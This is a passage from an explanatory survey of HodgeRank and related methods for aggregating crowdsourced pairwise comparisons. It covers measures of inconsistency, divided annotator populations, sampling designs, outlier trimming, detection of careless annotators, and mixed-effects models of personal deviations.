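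More labels per pair reduce the noise. Singh and Davidov consider m labels on every pair, with independent noise of variance σ² in each. As the number of items grows, the average squared residual per pair approaches

ψ² + σ²/m

where ψ² is the average squared size of the true cycles. If σ² is 1, noise alone contributes 0.25 with four labels per pair and 0.01 with a hundred. With at least two labels per pair, the analyst can estimate σ² from the spread of labels within each pair and test whether the residual is larger than noise would explain. A single label per pair gives no such estimate, so the test then needs a set of items that the analyst already believes to be free of cycles.

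In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping three-item cycles, Singh and Davidov's test detected the cycles 82% of the time. Kendall and Smith's count of cyclic triples detected them 8% of the time, and a version that also used the size of each contradiction detected them 50% of the time. The new test is more powerful because it combines evidence from all the pairs at once.

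They also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball, with 30 teams in each. The hypothesis that scores explain everything failed in all nine. The p-value, the probability of a residual at least this large from noise alone, was 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the other eight seasons. A separate search for teams involved in cycles identified 12 of the 30 in 2023–24. Lasting cycles could explain these results, but so could changes in team strength during a season, through injuries and trades. Singh and Davidov (2024) note in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that changes in strength over time can produce departures from a single set of scores.

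The test makes the certificate more rigorous, but it treats the spread of labels within a pair as noise. If annotators differ because they have different tastes, the test still counts their differences in σ², along with careless clicks.

### Two groups with opposite rankings

Suppose every annotator ranks three items in the order A, B, C and labels all three pairs to match. The mean flow is 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C. HodgeRank gives the items scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the fitted differences are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The residuals are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, and the cyclicity ratio is (3 × 1/9) / 3, or 1/9.

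This is not zero, even though nobody disagrees, because a label of +1 records A's win over C as no larger than A's win over B, while with scores the gap between A and C must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. Singh and Davidov point out more generally in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity* that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. In their three-item example with equally spaced scores, the majority order stays the same until the cyclic part is twice as strong as the linear part, a cyclicity ratio of 2/3. For n items that everyone ranks identically, the ratio is (n − 2)/(3n), which is 27% for ten items and approaches a third for long lists.

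Now suppose 60% of the annotators rank the items A, B, C and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The mean flow keeps its shape but shrinks to a fifth of its earlier size, so the scores and residuals do too. The cyclicity ratio divides one squared size by another, and both shrink by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

| Share holding A, B, C | Share holding C, B, A | Mean flow on each pair | Score of A | Cyclicity ratio | Squared error per label | Labels mispredicted |
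|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.67 | 1/9 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1/9 | 0.68 | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1/9 | 0.96 | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 50% |

The squared error is the average squared gap between an annotator's label and the fitted score difference. If c is the mean flow on each pair, the error is 1 − 8c²/9. Predicting 0 for every comparison would give an error of 1, so in the 60/40 case the common scores reduce the error by less than 4%. They also predict the wrong winner in 40% of comparisons. At 50/50 the mean flow is zero, all three items tie, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

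The absolute size of the residual is a worse measure than the ratio. The average squared residual falls from 1/9 under unanimity to 1/225 in the 60/40 case, which makes the ranking that 40% of people reject look 25 times more reliable than the one everyone accepts.

The Netflix test shows a similar effect in real data. The binary flow had a cyclicity ratio of 0.30%, far below the 1/9 of three unanimous annotators. Yet the fitted margin between *October Sky* and *Witness* was 0.4 percentage points, so customers either split almost evenly or gave both films the same rating. Even the 39-point margin between *Shakespeare in Love* and *The Waterboy* means that roughly three in ten customers, or more, did not prefer the winner. The low ratio shows that one set of scores describes the averages well, but not that most people share the ranking.

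Some of this disagreement is visible in the mean flow. When all labels are +1 or −1, the variance within a pair is 1 − ȳ², so an average of 0.2 indicates a deeply divided pair. But the averages don't show what kind of division it is. Two fixed groups of 60% and 40% with opposite rankings produce the same mean flow as a population in which every annotator, on every pair, has an independent 60% chance of choosing the item that comes earlier in the order A, B, C. Each person's three labels always fit one of the two opposite rankings in the first population, but this happens for only 28% of annotators in the second (0.6³ + 0.4³).

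### A decomposition for several annotators

Xu and colleagues extended the Hodge decomposition to individual labels. They write the label that annotator α gives to items i and j as the sum of five parts:

label = position bias + within-pair disagreement + score difference + triangular cycles + longer cycles

The within-pair disagreement is the label minus the pair's average. In the 60/40 case, it is 0.8 for someone in the majority and −1.2 for someone in the minority. These values sum to zero across each pair's annotators. Xu and colleagues describe this disagreement as a cycle too. If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, their labels form a two-item loop, and averaging merges the two labels into a single line in the comparison graph.

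For the three-item example, the average squared size of each part is:

| Part of the label | Everyone holds A, B, C | 60% hold A, B, C and 40% the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Within-pair disagreement | 0 | 0.960 |
| Score differences | 0.889 | 0.036 |
| Triangular cycles | 0.111 | 0.004 |
| Longer cycles | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The cyclicity ratio compares only the cycles with the scores, and the scores are eight times as large as the triangular cycles in both columns. Including the top row distinguishes the two cases.

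Position bias occurs when an annotator's labels depend on where an item appears on the screen. Suppose an annotator always clicks the left-hand picture. With A on the left, the label for A over B is +1. With B on the left, the label for B over A is also +1, though a consistent annotator who preferred A would have given −1. Xu and colleagues define the bias as half the sum of the two labels, which is 1 here, and subtracting it from either label leaves 0. Since few annotators see each pair in both arrangements, they also propose fitting one constant per annotator, and they read a large constant as a sign of carelessness.

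They treat the cyclic parts, including within-pair disagreement, as mainly noise and outliers, though the decomposition does not require that reading. It measures how much annotators differ on each pair, but that measure is 0.96 both when annotators belong to two fixed groups and when each one independently has a 60% chance of preferring a given item. Distinguishing these cases requires following each annotator from one pair to the next. A 2016 model does this by giving every annotator a personal deviation from the common scores.

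### Finding who disagrees

Sargsyan (2026), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, makes the related objection that merging all comparisons into one flow loses track of who made them. Sargsyan's method traces a contradiction to particular pairs of people, while HodgeRank can trace it to particular pairs of items. The method uses a sheaf, a mathematical structure for checking whether separate pieces of data agree where they overlap.

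The method draws a graph with a point for each annotator and a line between any two who have ranked some of the same items. A line is a conflict if the two people order their shared items differently, and the incompatibility index is the number of conflicts. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose three rankings form a Condorcet cycle, all three lines are conflicts. If ten annotators all rank the items A, B, C, none of the 45 lines is a conflict. If six rank them A, B, C and four rank them in reverse, 24 of the 45 lines are conflicts. The index therefore distinguishes these last two cases, which have the same cyclicity ratio.

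The index, though, counts two people who differ on one pair among a hundred items the same as two who reverse each other's whole ranking. Even with three items, two random rankings conflict five times out of six. When Sargsyan simulated a committee of 50 people with random rankings of eight items, 174 of the 179 lines were conflicts. At that level the index gives little information about which disagreements matter.

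The index can also miss a contradiction that HodgeRank detects. Suppose one person has seen only A and B and prefers A, another has seen only B and C and prefers B, and a third has seen only C and A and prefers C. Any two people have only one item in common, so no two can disagree and the index is zero. HodgeRank gives all three items the same score, and the cyclicity ratio is 1. Sargsyan recognises this limitation and adds a step that merges people's rankings and checks the combined preferences for a cycle.

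### The influence of prolific annotators

Least squares gives every comparison the same weight, so people who make more comparisons have more influence on the common scores. In the earlier example, 60 annotators hold A, B, C and 40 hold the reverse. If each member of the minority labels every pair twice, each pair has 60 labels in one direction and 80 in the other. The mean flow becomes −20/140, or −0.14, and HodgeRank ranks the items C, B, A because the minority supplied more labels. The cyclicity ratio is still 1/9.

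Crowdsourcing makes unequal contributions likely because, as Xu and colleagues observe, online workers can do as much or as little of a task as they wish. In one of the researchers' datasets, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of how difficult documents were to read, an average of about 20 each.

With star ratings, a person's weight grows roughly with the square of the number of items they have rated. The average Netflix customer has rated about ten times as many films as someone who has rated 20, but has 114 times as much weight.

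Equal weight per comparison is the right choice if all annotators share the same true scores and differ only by independent noise of equal size, because each label is then an equally good measurement. If people have different tastes, the same rule averages over labels instead of people. Dividing each person's weights by their number of labels would restore the 60% majority in the example. The estimate would be noisier, though, since someone who answered one question would count as much as someone who answered two hundred. HodgeRank allows this change, and Jiang and colleagues write that their choice of weights is "not intended to be rigid".

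### Grouping voters

In fairness, HodgeRank's inventors never meant one ranking to serve everyone. Jiang and colleagues wrote that a "voter" could be a whole group of people with similar tastes. They called sorting people into such groups an equally important problem but said they would not address it. Xu and colleagues also mention grouped and personalised scores as possible extensions.

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues suggested defining an interest group as a set of voters with little inconsistency among them. This works for Ana, Ben and Cleo, who have a cyclicity ratio of 1 together but only 1/9 individually, so the criterion favours separating them. It fails for the 60/40 population, where the ratio is 1/9 for the majority, for the minority and for everyone together. Separating the two sides would not lower the ratio, even though they disagree about every pair.

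## Too few comparisons, careless clicks and manipulation, 2011 to 2024

From 2011, Yuan Yao, one of HodgeRank's inventors, and several colleagues used the method to assess the quality of videos and images. Engineers who compress or transmit video need to know how good the result looks to people. The usual test asks viewers for a mark from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and averages the marks, so it has the same problems as star ratings. Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk offered a cheap way to collect pairwise comparisons instead.

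*HodgeRank on Random Graphs* (Yao, 2011) describes the dataset that most of this work relied on. It contains ten reference videos, each with 15 distorted versions. Viewers compared only versions of the same video, so there are ten comparison graphs, each with 16 items and 120 pairs. In a laboratory, 209 observers supplied 32 labels for every pair, or 38,400 in total. A second dataset covers 15 reference images in the same way, but its labels were collected over the internet and are spread unevenly over the pairs.

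The researchers assumed that each item has one true quality and that people who disagree about it are making errors. Xu, Yan and Yao (2014) warn in *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* that unsupervised annotators may answer "perfunctorily, carelessly, or dishonestly", and that analysts have to find and remove such answers.

### How precise the scores are

Suppose each label equals the true score difference plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Put all the labels in a vector y, and let D be a matrix with one row per label, containing +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Then y = Ds + ε, where ε holds the errors, and the graph Laplacian is L = DᵀD. If the graph is connected and the true scores add up to zero, HodgeRank's estimate is

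ŝ = L†Dᵀy = s + L†Dᵀε

where L† is the Moore–Penrose inverse of L. The covariance of the estimate is therefore

L†Dᵀ(σ²I)DL† = σ²L†LL† = σ²L†

Apart from σ², this depends only on which pairs people compare and how often, so an analyst can work out the relative precision of two designs before collecting any labels.

With 16 items and 120 labels, an analyst could label every pair once, and the difference between any two scores would have a variance of σ²/8. Alternatively, the analyst could arrange the items in a chain and use eight labels on each of the 15 neighbouring pairs. The difference between neighbours' scores would also have a variance of σ²/8, but errors add up along the chain, so the difference between the two ends would have a variance of 15σ²/8. Labelling every pair does better because it also compares each pair indirectly through each of the other 14 items. Each indirect comparison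 gives as much information as half a direct label, so together with the one direct label they are equivalent to eight.

Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, measure the steadiness of a ranking by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged.) The least certain combination of scores has variance σ²/λ₂. In the example, λ₂ is 16 when every pair has a label and about 0.31 for the chain. It approaches zero when a graph is close to splitting into two parts. Osting and colleagues show that, for random samples of pairs, λ₂ is close to the number of comparisons involving the least-compared item, so one rarely compared item is enough to make it small.

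### How many pairs a random sample needs

Crowdsourcing sites often pick pairs at random. If each pair enters the comparison graph independently with probability p, the result is an Erdős–Rényi random graph, which mathematicians have studied since 1959. Yao used two results about such graphs that hold as the number of items n becomes large.

The graph is almost certainly connected if p is well above (log n)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. An item has no comparisons with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), or roughly e^(−pn). The expected number of such items is about n e^(−pn), which falls to 1 when p reaches (log n)/n.

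p has to be well above n^(−1/2) to avoid harmonic cycles, the long loops that no triangles fill. Two items have about np² common neighbours on average, which is 1 when p is n^(−1/2). When p is much larger, nearly every line belongs to many triangles, and these fill the loops.

| Items | All pairs | Pairs at a rate of (log n)/n | Pairs at a rate of n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 21 | 30 |
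| 30 | 435 | 49 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,450 | 15,796 |

The saving is greatest for large sets. With 1,000 items, the two thresholds are 0.7% and 3.2% of all pairs.

These numbers give the scale of the task but are too low to use as targets. For 30 items, sampling at a rate that yields about 49 pairs leaves at least one item with no comparisons more than half the time. Doubling the rate reduces that risk to about 2%. For 16 items, Yao recommends sampling 90 pairs, or 75% of the total, to make the graph connected and free of unfilled loops with high probability. In the video data, harmonic cycles made up more than half of the inconsistency until the sample reached 25% of the pairs, and they fell to nearly zero only after 70%.

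### When one person's errors are related

The formula σ²L† understates the uncertainty in the scores when labels from the same annotator share an error. Someone who dislikes blur more than most people do will mark down a blurred image in every comparison, so further labels from that person repeat the error instead of averaging it out. A habit of clicking on the left has the same effect if one item usually appears there, but randomizing the items' positions prevents this.

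Suppose ten annotators each judge all 120 pairs of 16 items. Each label has an error variance of 1, half of it from personal taste that stays the same throughout and half from independent slips. The formula treats the 1,200 errors as independent and gives the difference between two scores a variance of 0.0125. The slips contribute 0.006 and the ten annotators' tastes contribute 0.05, so the actual variance is 0.056, 4.5 times as large.

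If the same ten people judge everything again, the variance given by the formula halves, but the true variance falls only to 0.053. Recruiting ten more people instead would reduce the true variance to 0.028. When tastes differ, the number of annotators therefore matters more than the number of labels, and neither L nor the sampling thresholds reflects this.

### Choosing the next pair

An analyst who controls which pairs people see can do better than choosing them at random. In *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) start from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information data contain about unknown quantities, which is L/σ² for HodgeRank. They propose collecting the comparisons that make λ₂ as large as possible, which amounts to building a well-connected graph.

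Finding the best set of pairs is NP-hard, so later work adds one pair at a time. The analyst computes the eigenvector v for λ₂ and chooses the two items with the largest (v_i − v_j)² for the next comparison. If the graph consists of two clusters joined by a single line, v is positive on one cluster and negative on the other, so the rule picks a pair that links them. The rule doesn't use the annotators' answers, so careless answers can't affect which pairs it picks.

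In their 2017 paper on information maximisation, Xu and colleagues compared this rule with one that does use the answers. The second rule keeps a running estimate of all the scores and their uncertainty, and picks the pair whose next label should change that estimate most. This favours pairs whose difference is still uncertain and pairs that are nearly tied. If the fitted gap is g and the chance of a +1 label is (1 + g)/2, the expected squared error in predicting the label is 1 − g². That is 1 for a tie but only 0.36 for a gap of 0.8, so a label on a lopsided pair usually adds little.

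They tested both rules on 16 simulated items, with 30–35% of the labels wrong. Both recovered the true order better than random sampling with the same number of labels, with little difference between them. Both also shortened the stage during which the graph contained unfilled loops. On the video data, the rule that uses labels did slightly better. It also beat Crowd-BT, an earlier method based on the Bradley–Terry model, by roughly 5% on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orders. For one reference video, 100 runs took 18 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for Crowd-BT.

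The real data have no known true ranking, so the researchers used the ranking from all the labels as the standard. The tests therefore measure how quickly a small sample reproduces the full dataset's result, including any errors in it. A few wrong answers at the start can lead the rule that uses labels to choose the wrong pairs, and the simpler rule is then sometimes more efficient. When a population is evenly split over a pair, the pair remains a near-tie however many people judge it, so the rule that uses labels keeps choosing it even though more labels can't settle it.

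The advantage over random sampling is also limited to small or sparse datasets. Osting and colleagues simulated 16 items and found that the gap narrowed as they reversed more of the labels, from 0% to 10% and then 30%. It also narrowed as they compared more of the possible pairs, provided the random sample did not repeat pairs. They recommend choosing pairs deliberately until about half have a label, then sampling randomly without repeats. For very large sets they recommend plain random sampling, since the differences almost disappear and many people can work in parallel.

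### Limiting the pull of surprising labels

More comparisons reduce ordinary noise, but least squares remains sensitive to labels that are badly wrong. A label's effect on the scores is proportional to its residual, the gap between the label and the fitted difference. If the fitted difference is 0.8, a label of +1 has a residual of 0.2 and a label of −1 has a residual of −1.8, so the second has nine times the effect. When a pair has few labels, a single one can decide the order. In the photography club, the snow picture scored 0.3 and the cat 0.5. If one of the three members who chose the cat over the snow had clicked the snow by mistake, the snow would have scored 0.7 and ranked above the cat.

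The problem is worse when labels record the margin of victory. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) ranked the 30 NBA teams by points margin, using 1,230 games from the 2010–11 season. Their method identified 13 games as outliers, meaning they fit the rest of the data unusually badly. Four were Atlanta Hawks losses by 32 to 41 points. Without the outliers, the Hawks moved from 18th to 15th.

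The method uses a loss function that the statistician Peter Huber introduced. For a residual r and a chosen limit λ, Huber's loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ, and λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ

Small residuals count as in least squares. Beyond the limit, the loss grows in a straight line, so no label pulls harder than λ.

The same fit has a second form that identifies the outliers. Give each label its own correction e, and minimise

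Σ [½(y − (s_i − s_j) − e)² + λ|e|]

This is a LASSO problem, a type of fit whose penalty sets most of the unknowns to exactly zero. For a label with residual r, the best correction is zero if |r| is at most λ. Otherwise it has the same sign as r and size |r| − λ. Substituting this correction into the sum gives Huber's loss again. The labels with nonzero corrections are the suspected outliers, and gradually lowering λ ranks all the labels from most to least suspicious. In the Hodge decomposition, the corrections account for the cyclic part of the labels, including disagreement within each pair, by changing as few labels as possible.

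LASSO biases the scores because each outlier keeps an influence of λ, although dropping the outliers and refitting by least squares removes most of this bias. LASSO is also slow, because it has one unknown per label. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a faster step-by-step method and tested it by reconstructing a 29,322-pixel photograph from 346,737 brightness comparisons, 10% of which they had corrupted. The reconstruction had an error of 0.17%, against 1.66% for ordinary least squares. None of their LASSO software could handle a problem of that size.

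### Trimmed squares

Xu, Yan and Yao proposed iterative least trimmed squares, which discards outliers altogether. If the analyst knows that there are K of them, the procedure is:

1. Fit the scores by least squares.
2. Discard the K labels with the largest squared residuals.
3. Refit the scores to the remaining labels, and repeat until the discarded set stops changing.

Neither step can increase the sum of squared errors, and there are only finitely many sets to discard, so the procedure always stops. Its solution may be only locally optimal.

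K is usually unknown. The adaptive version first fits all the labels, counts those that contradict the fitted order, and discards three-quarters as many labels. It then raises the number discarded by 3% each round until it equals the number of contradicting labels.

To test it, the researchers gave 16 items a true order, generated labels that followed it, and reversed a random share of them. Precision is the share of discarded labels that had been reversed, and recall is the share of reversed labels that the method discarded. The researchers supplied the true number of outliers to the LASSO runs, which gave them an advantage and made their precision and recall equal.

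| Labels reversed | Trimmed squares, 1,000 labels: precision / recall | LASSO, 1,000 labels: both | Trimmed squares, 5,000 labels: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% / 99% | 96% | 100% / 100% |
| 30% | 94% / 94% | 91% | 100% / 100% |
| 40% | 83% / 81% | 81% | 96% / 96% |
| 50% | 51% / 44% | 51% | 50% / 47% |

At 50% the labels contain no information about the true order, so every method is reduced to guessing.

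Trimmed squares was up to 190 times as fast as LASSO. It reached that ratio on 1,000 labels with 15% reversed, where 100 runs took 3.65 seconds and LASSO took 690. With 5,000 labels and 5% reversed, it was about 97 times as fast. In a follow-up, *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017) report smaller speed-ups of nearly 8 times when the number of outliers is unknown and 90 times when it is known.

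The follow-up also proves that related procedures find the true outliers under strict conditions. In an example with ten items and one label on each of the 45 pairs, the conditions hold for one outlier but fail for two. The simulations suggest that the procedures work well beyond this range, though without a guarantee.

In the real data, the adaptive version discarded far more. It removed 716 of 3,840 labels (18.65%) for one reference video and 173 of 1,655 (10.45%) for one reference image. (The paper prints the video count as 761, but both its percentage and its table of votes give 716.) Trimming the video labels brought little benefit because the ranking was already stable. Only three of the 16 videos changed places, and they were next to one another in the original order.

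### A sincere minority looks like a set of outliers

The simulations produced outliers by reversing correct labels, so every outlier was an error. In real data, an outlier is only a label that the common scores fit badly, and a careful annotator with unusual taste produces many of them.

The 716 discarded video labels are exactly those that contradict the final ranking, because the adaptive rule stops when no remaining label disagrees with the order. Huber's method can behave the same way. Xu and colleagues suggest a limit of λ = 1 for labels of +1 and −1. With that limit, every label against the fitted order counts as an outlier, while a label in favour counts as one only if the fitted difference exceeds 2.

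In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three items A, B, C and 40% rank them in reverse. Adaptive trimming discards every label from the minority. The remaining labels give the same scores and the same squared error as a unanimous population, so an analyst who saw only the cleaned data could not tell that 40% of annotators hold the opposite view.

The removal of outliers can be arbitrary. When 32 observers compared two of the videos, 17 preferred one and 15 the other. Trimmed squares discarded the 15 votes as outliers, while LASSO discarded the 17, although a vote that close doesn't suggest that either side was careless.

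*Robust Statistical Ranking* describes a disagreement over two pictures in its image data, one blurred and the other with blocky patches in the background. Seven annotators preferred the blocky picture and four the blurred one. Xu and colleagues explain that people who looked at the foreground were bothered by the blur, while people who looked at the whole image noticed the blocks. After they removed the 5% most suspicious labels, the blurred picture ranked higher, reversing the seven-to-four vote. They then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred picture.

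This result supports using the method to predict the majority, because indirect comparisons through other images corrected a small and misleading vote. But it also shows that the discarded labels need not be mistakes, since one person in five preferred the other picture even under laboratory conditions. The basketball and tennis data show the same thing. The Hawks did lose those four games, and one of the tennis "outliers" was Nikolay Davydenko's win over Rafael Nadal.

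An older check is fairer to annotators with minority opinions. In 2009 K.-T. Chen and colleagues proposed judging annotators by how often their own preferences avoid cycles, so someone who consistently holds an unpopular ranking gets a perfect score. However, the check only works for annotators who have judged all three pairs in many triples, which is rare when each person sees only a few pairs. It would also pass a lazy annotator whose clicks happened to be consistent.

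### Flagging careless annotators

Another approach is to look for behaviour that taste can't explain. If a website places items on the left or right at random, a careful annotator has no reason to favour one side, whatever their preferences. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, used this to detect annotators with a position bias.

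It is difficult to decide how many people to flag, because among hundreds of annotators some will favour one side by chance. The researchers used a knockoff filter to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged people who are unbiased. For each annotator, the analyst adds an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the rest of the data as the real bias term but no true effect. If the fit selects some of these artificial variables, a similar number of its real selections are probably false too. The analyst then sets the threshold so that the estimated share of false selections is at most 10%.

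In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased annotators, the filter found between 48 and 50 of the biased ones on average. The actual share of false discoveries was between 10% and 13%, slightly above the target in most settings. It also flagged people in four real datasets:

| Task | Annotators | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two people looks older | 94 | 17 |
| Which of two texts is harder to read | 346 | 6 |
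| Which of two colleges is more attractive | 340 | 36 |
| Which of two versions of one image looks better | 342 in the full dataset | 20 |

In the image task, all 20 had clicked mostly or only on the left. The researchers checked the website and found that it selected the left-hand button by default, so anyone in a hurry could accept it.

The best evidence that correcting for the flagged annotators helps comes from the age task, where the true ages are known. The correction changed the order of several closely matched photographs and brought the ranking closer to the true order. The college task has no known correct ranking to compare against.

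Even this method partly measures agreement with the majority. Two annotators in the reading task each clicked left six times out of six, but the filter flagged only the one who had matched the common ranking three times, not the one who had matched it five times. Six answers are weak evidence, so a person with unusual judgments could be flagged here because the items they preferred happened to appear on the left. A consistent preference for one side is much stronger evidence of careless clicking when the record is longer.

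### Deliberate manipulation

Careless answers are more or less random, but someone with a stake in the result can supply false ones that all favour the same outcome. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, review earlier studies in which an attacker could add, delete or reverse comparisons after an organiser had collected them. Those studies found that attackers could disrupt a ranking and, in later work, that they could aim for a particular order.

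Ma and colleagues object that such attackers have unrealistic powers, since nobody can change the score of a finished match or a ballot already cast. They studied a weaker attacker who can only add false comparisons during collection and doesn't know what honest data will arrive later. This attacker could still determine which item came first under HodgeRank and under Rank Centrality, another widely used method. They conclude that the collection stage needs its own protection, because inventing a comparison is far easier than verifying where one came from.

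Removing outliers gives limited protection, because it favours whichever side supplied more labels. In the earlier example where 40 prolific annotators outweighed 60 others, adaptive trimming would discard every label from the 60.

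## Giving each annotator a deviation, 2016

With trimming, an analyst either keeps or discards a label that contradicts the common ranking. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, kept all the labels and let some annotators have their own rankings. They argue that a global consensus can mislead because people judge by different criteria. Their model therefore attributes HodgeRank's cycles to personal rankings, position bias and noise.

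### The model

When item i is on the left and item j on the right, the label that annotator u gives is

y_ij^u = (s_i + δ_i^u) − (s_j + δ_j^u) + γ^u + ε_ij^u

All annotators share the common score s_i. The preference deviation δ_i^u is the amount by which annotator u's own score for item i differs from s_i. The position bias γ^u is positive for someone who tends to click the left-hand picture and negative for someone who tends to click the right-hand one. The term ε is random noise with an average of zero. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines shared effects with effects that vary from person to person.

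In the photography club, the common scores were 0.9 for the harbour and 0.5 for the cat. Suppose one member, Dana, has deviations of −0.1 for the harbour and +0.5 for the cat. Her scores are then 0.8 for the harbour and 1.0 for the cat, so the model predicts that she prefers the cat by 0.2, while the common scores favour the harbour by 0.4. If she also has a position bias of 0.1 towards the left, her predicted margin for the cat is 0.3 when it appears on the left and 0.1 when it appears on the right.

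This flexibility adds many unknowns. With n items, each annotator has n deviations and one position bias. The paper's age task, with 94 annotators and 30 faces, has 2,914 personal unknowns to estimate from 14,011 labels. Its college task, with 340 annotators and 261 colleges, has 89,080 to estimate from only 8,823 labels. Without some restriction, the model could fit much of the noise as if it were personal preference.

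The labels also can't determine how much of a score belongs to the common ranking and how much to personal taste. If we add 1 to the harbour's common score and subtract 1 from every annotator's deviation for the harbour, every prediction stays the same.

Xu and colleagues deal with both problems by assuming that most annotators follow the common ranking and only a small set deviates. A penalty on the personal terms expresses this:

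P = Σ_u |γ^u| + Σ_u √(Σ_i (δ_i^u)²)

The second sum adds up the length of each annotator's list of deviations. The square root groups one person's deviations together, so they are normally either all zero, which means that person follows the common ranking, or all free to differ from zero. An ordinary LASSO penalty on each deviation separately could instead free Dana's score for the cat and hold her other scores at the common values. A penalty on squared deviations without the root would give everyone a small nonzero deviation, because the square of a small number adds almost nothing to the penalty.

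The penalty also makes the common ranking closer to a median than to HodgeRank's mean. Among solutions that fit the labels equally well, it favours the one whose common scores have the smallest total distance from people's own scores. If 60 people hold one set of scores and 40 hold another, that total is smallest when the common scores match those of the 60, whereas an average would fall between the two sets.

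### How the fit proceeds

The fitting method, linearized Bregman iteration, came from image restoration, where it recovers large features of a picture before small ones. It is the fast step-by-step method from the work on outliers, applied here to whole annotators instead of single labels. It runs as follows:

1. Set every deviation and position bias to zero, and fit the common scores by plain HodgeRank.
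2. For each annotator, compute the residuals, which are the gaps between their labels and the current predictions. For each item, add up the residuals of that person's comparisons, with signs chosen so that a positive sum means they like the item more than the model predicts. This list of sums is the gradient g^u.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to a running total z^u for that annotator.
4. Keep the annotator's deviations at zero while the length of z^u is at most 1. Once it passes 1, let them grow.
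5. Refit the common scores to the labels after subtracting the current deviations and position biases, and return to step 2.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

z^u ← z^u + (α/m) g^u

δ^u = κ (1 − 1/‖z^u‖) z^u if ‖z^u‖ > 1, and 0 otherwise

Here m is the total number of labels, α is the step size, and κ sets how fast a deviation grows once the annotator has passed the threshold. Each position bias has its own running total but uses the same threshold.

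In the population where 60 annotators rank three items A, B, C and 40 rank them in reverse, suppose everyone labels each pair once and there is no position bias. HodgeRank starts with common scores of 0.133, 0 and −0.133. For item A, the gradient is 1.6 for each member of the majority and −2.4 for each member of the minority, who are further from the common scores. The minority's running totals therefore grow one and a half times as fast, and they reach the threshold when the majority's are two-thirds of the way there. If κ is large, the minority's deviations then grow quickly to −1.33, 0 and 1.33, while the common scores move to 0.67, 0 and −0.67. The majority's gradients are then zero, so their deviations stay at zero. The squared error per label falls from 0.96 to 0.11.

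The new common scores are exactly those of a unanimous population, as they were after trimming. Unlike trimming, this method preserves the minority's disagreement in their deviations, which show that 40 people hold the opposite ranking. An analyst who looks only at the common scores will miss this.

The outcome is the same if each member of the minority labels every pair twice, although plain HodgeRank then ranks the items C, B, A. Under the normal equations, the two groups' total gradients sum to zero. The smaller group therefore has the larger gradient per person, however many labels it supplies, and its members reach the threshold first. With two consistent groups like these, the common ranking follows the majority of people instead of the majority of labels. An attacker could still control the common ranking by opening extra accounts, since each account counts as a person.

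### Why some annotators deviate first

The order in which annotators pass the threshold depends on how far they deviate and how much they have labelled. If someone with true deviations δ judges N random pairs of n items, their gradient at the start is on average about

g^u ≈ 2N δ / (n − 1)

Doubling either the deviation or the number of labels halves the time it takes to reach the threshold. Random errors also contribute to the gradient, but their contribution grows only with the square root of the number of labels. A real deviation is therefore easier to detect when an annotator has supplied many labels. In both the simulation and the age data, Xu and colleagues found that the annotators who passed the threshold early were, as expected, those who were far from the common ranking and had labeled many pairs.

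Waiting for a threshold resembles LASSO, but the estimates afterwards are different. Osher, Ruan and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions*, compare the methods on the simplest possible case, a single measurement y of one unknown. Let t be the time the iteration has run, which plays the role of 1/λ in LASSO. Both methods give an estimate of zero until t reaches 1/y, so larger signals appear sooner. After that they give:

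| Method | Estimate after the threshold | Value for y = 0.5 at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | y − 1/t | 0.25 |
| Linearized Bregman iteration, in very small steps | y(1 − e^(−κ(t − 1/y))) | 0.43 if κ = 1, nearly 0.5 if κ = 10 |

LASSO shrinks the estimate as long as its penalty is active, whereas the Bregman estimate approaches the full measurement almost at once when κ is large. The Bregman method also produces the whole sequence of models, from no deviations to many, in a single run, while LASSO needs a separate solution for each λ.

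Osher and colleagues proved that if the method stops at a suitable time, it can, with high probability, select exactly the right effects and estimate them without bias. This requires the true effects to be large enough and not too strongly correlated with the irrelevant ones. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and a separate penalty on each unknown, so it does not directly cover grouped deviations fitted to labels of +1 and −1.

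Without early stopping, the iteration would give almost everyone a personal ranking, much of it fitted to noise. Xu and colleagues choose the stopping time by cross-validation. They split the training labels into several parts, hold out each part in turn, fit the model to the rest, and record the error on the held-out part at a series of times. They stop at the time with the lowest average error.

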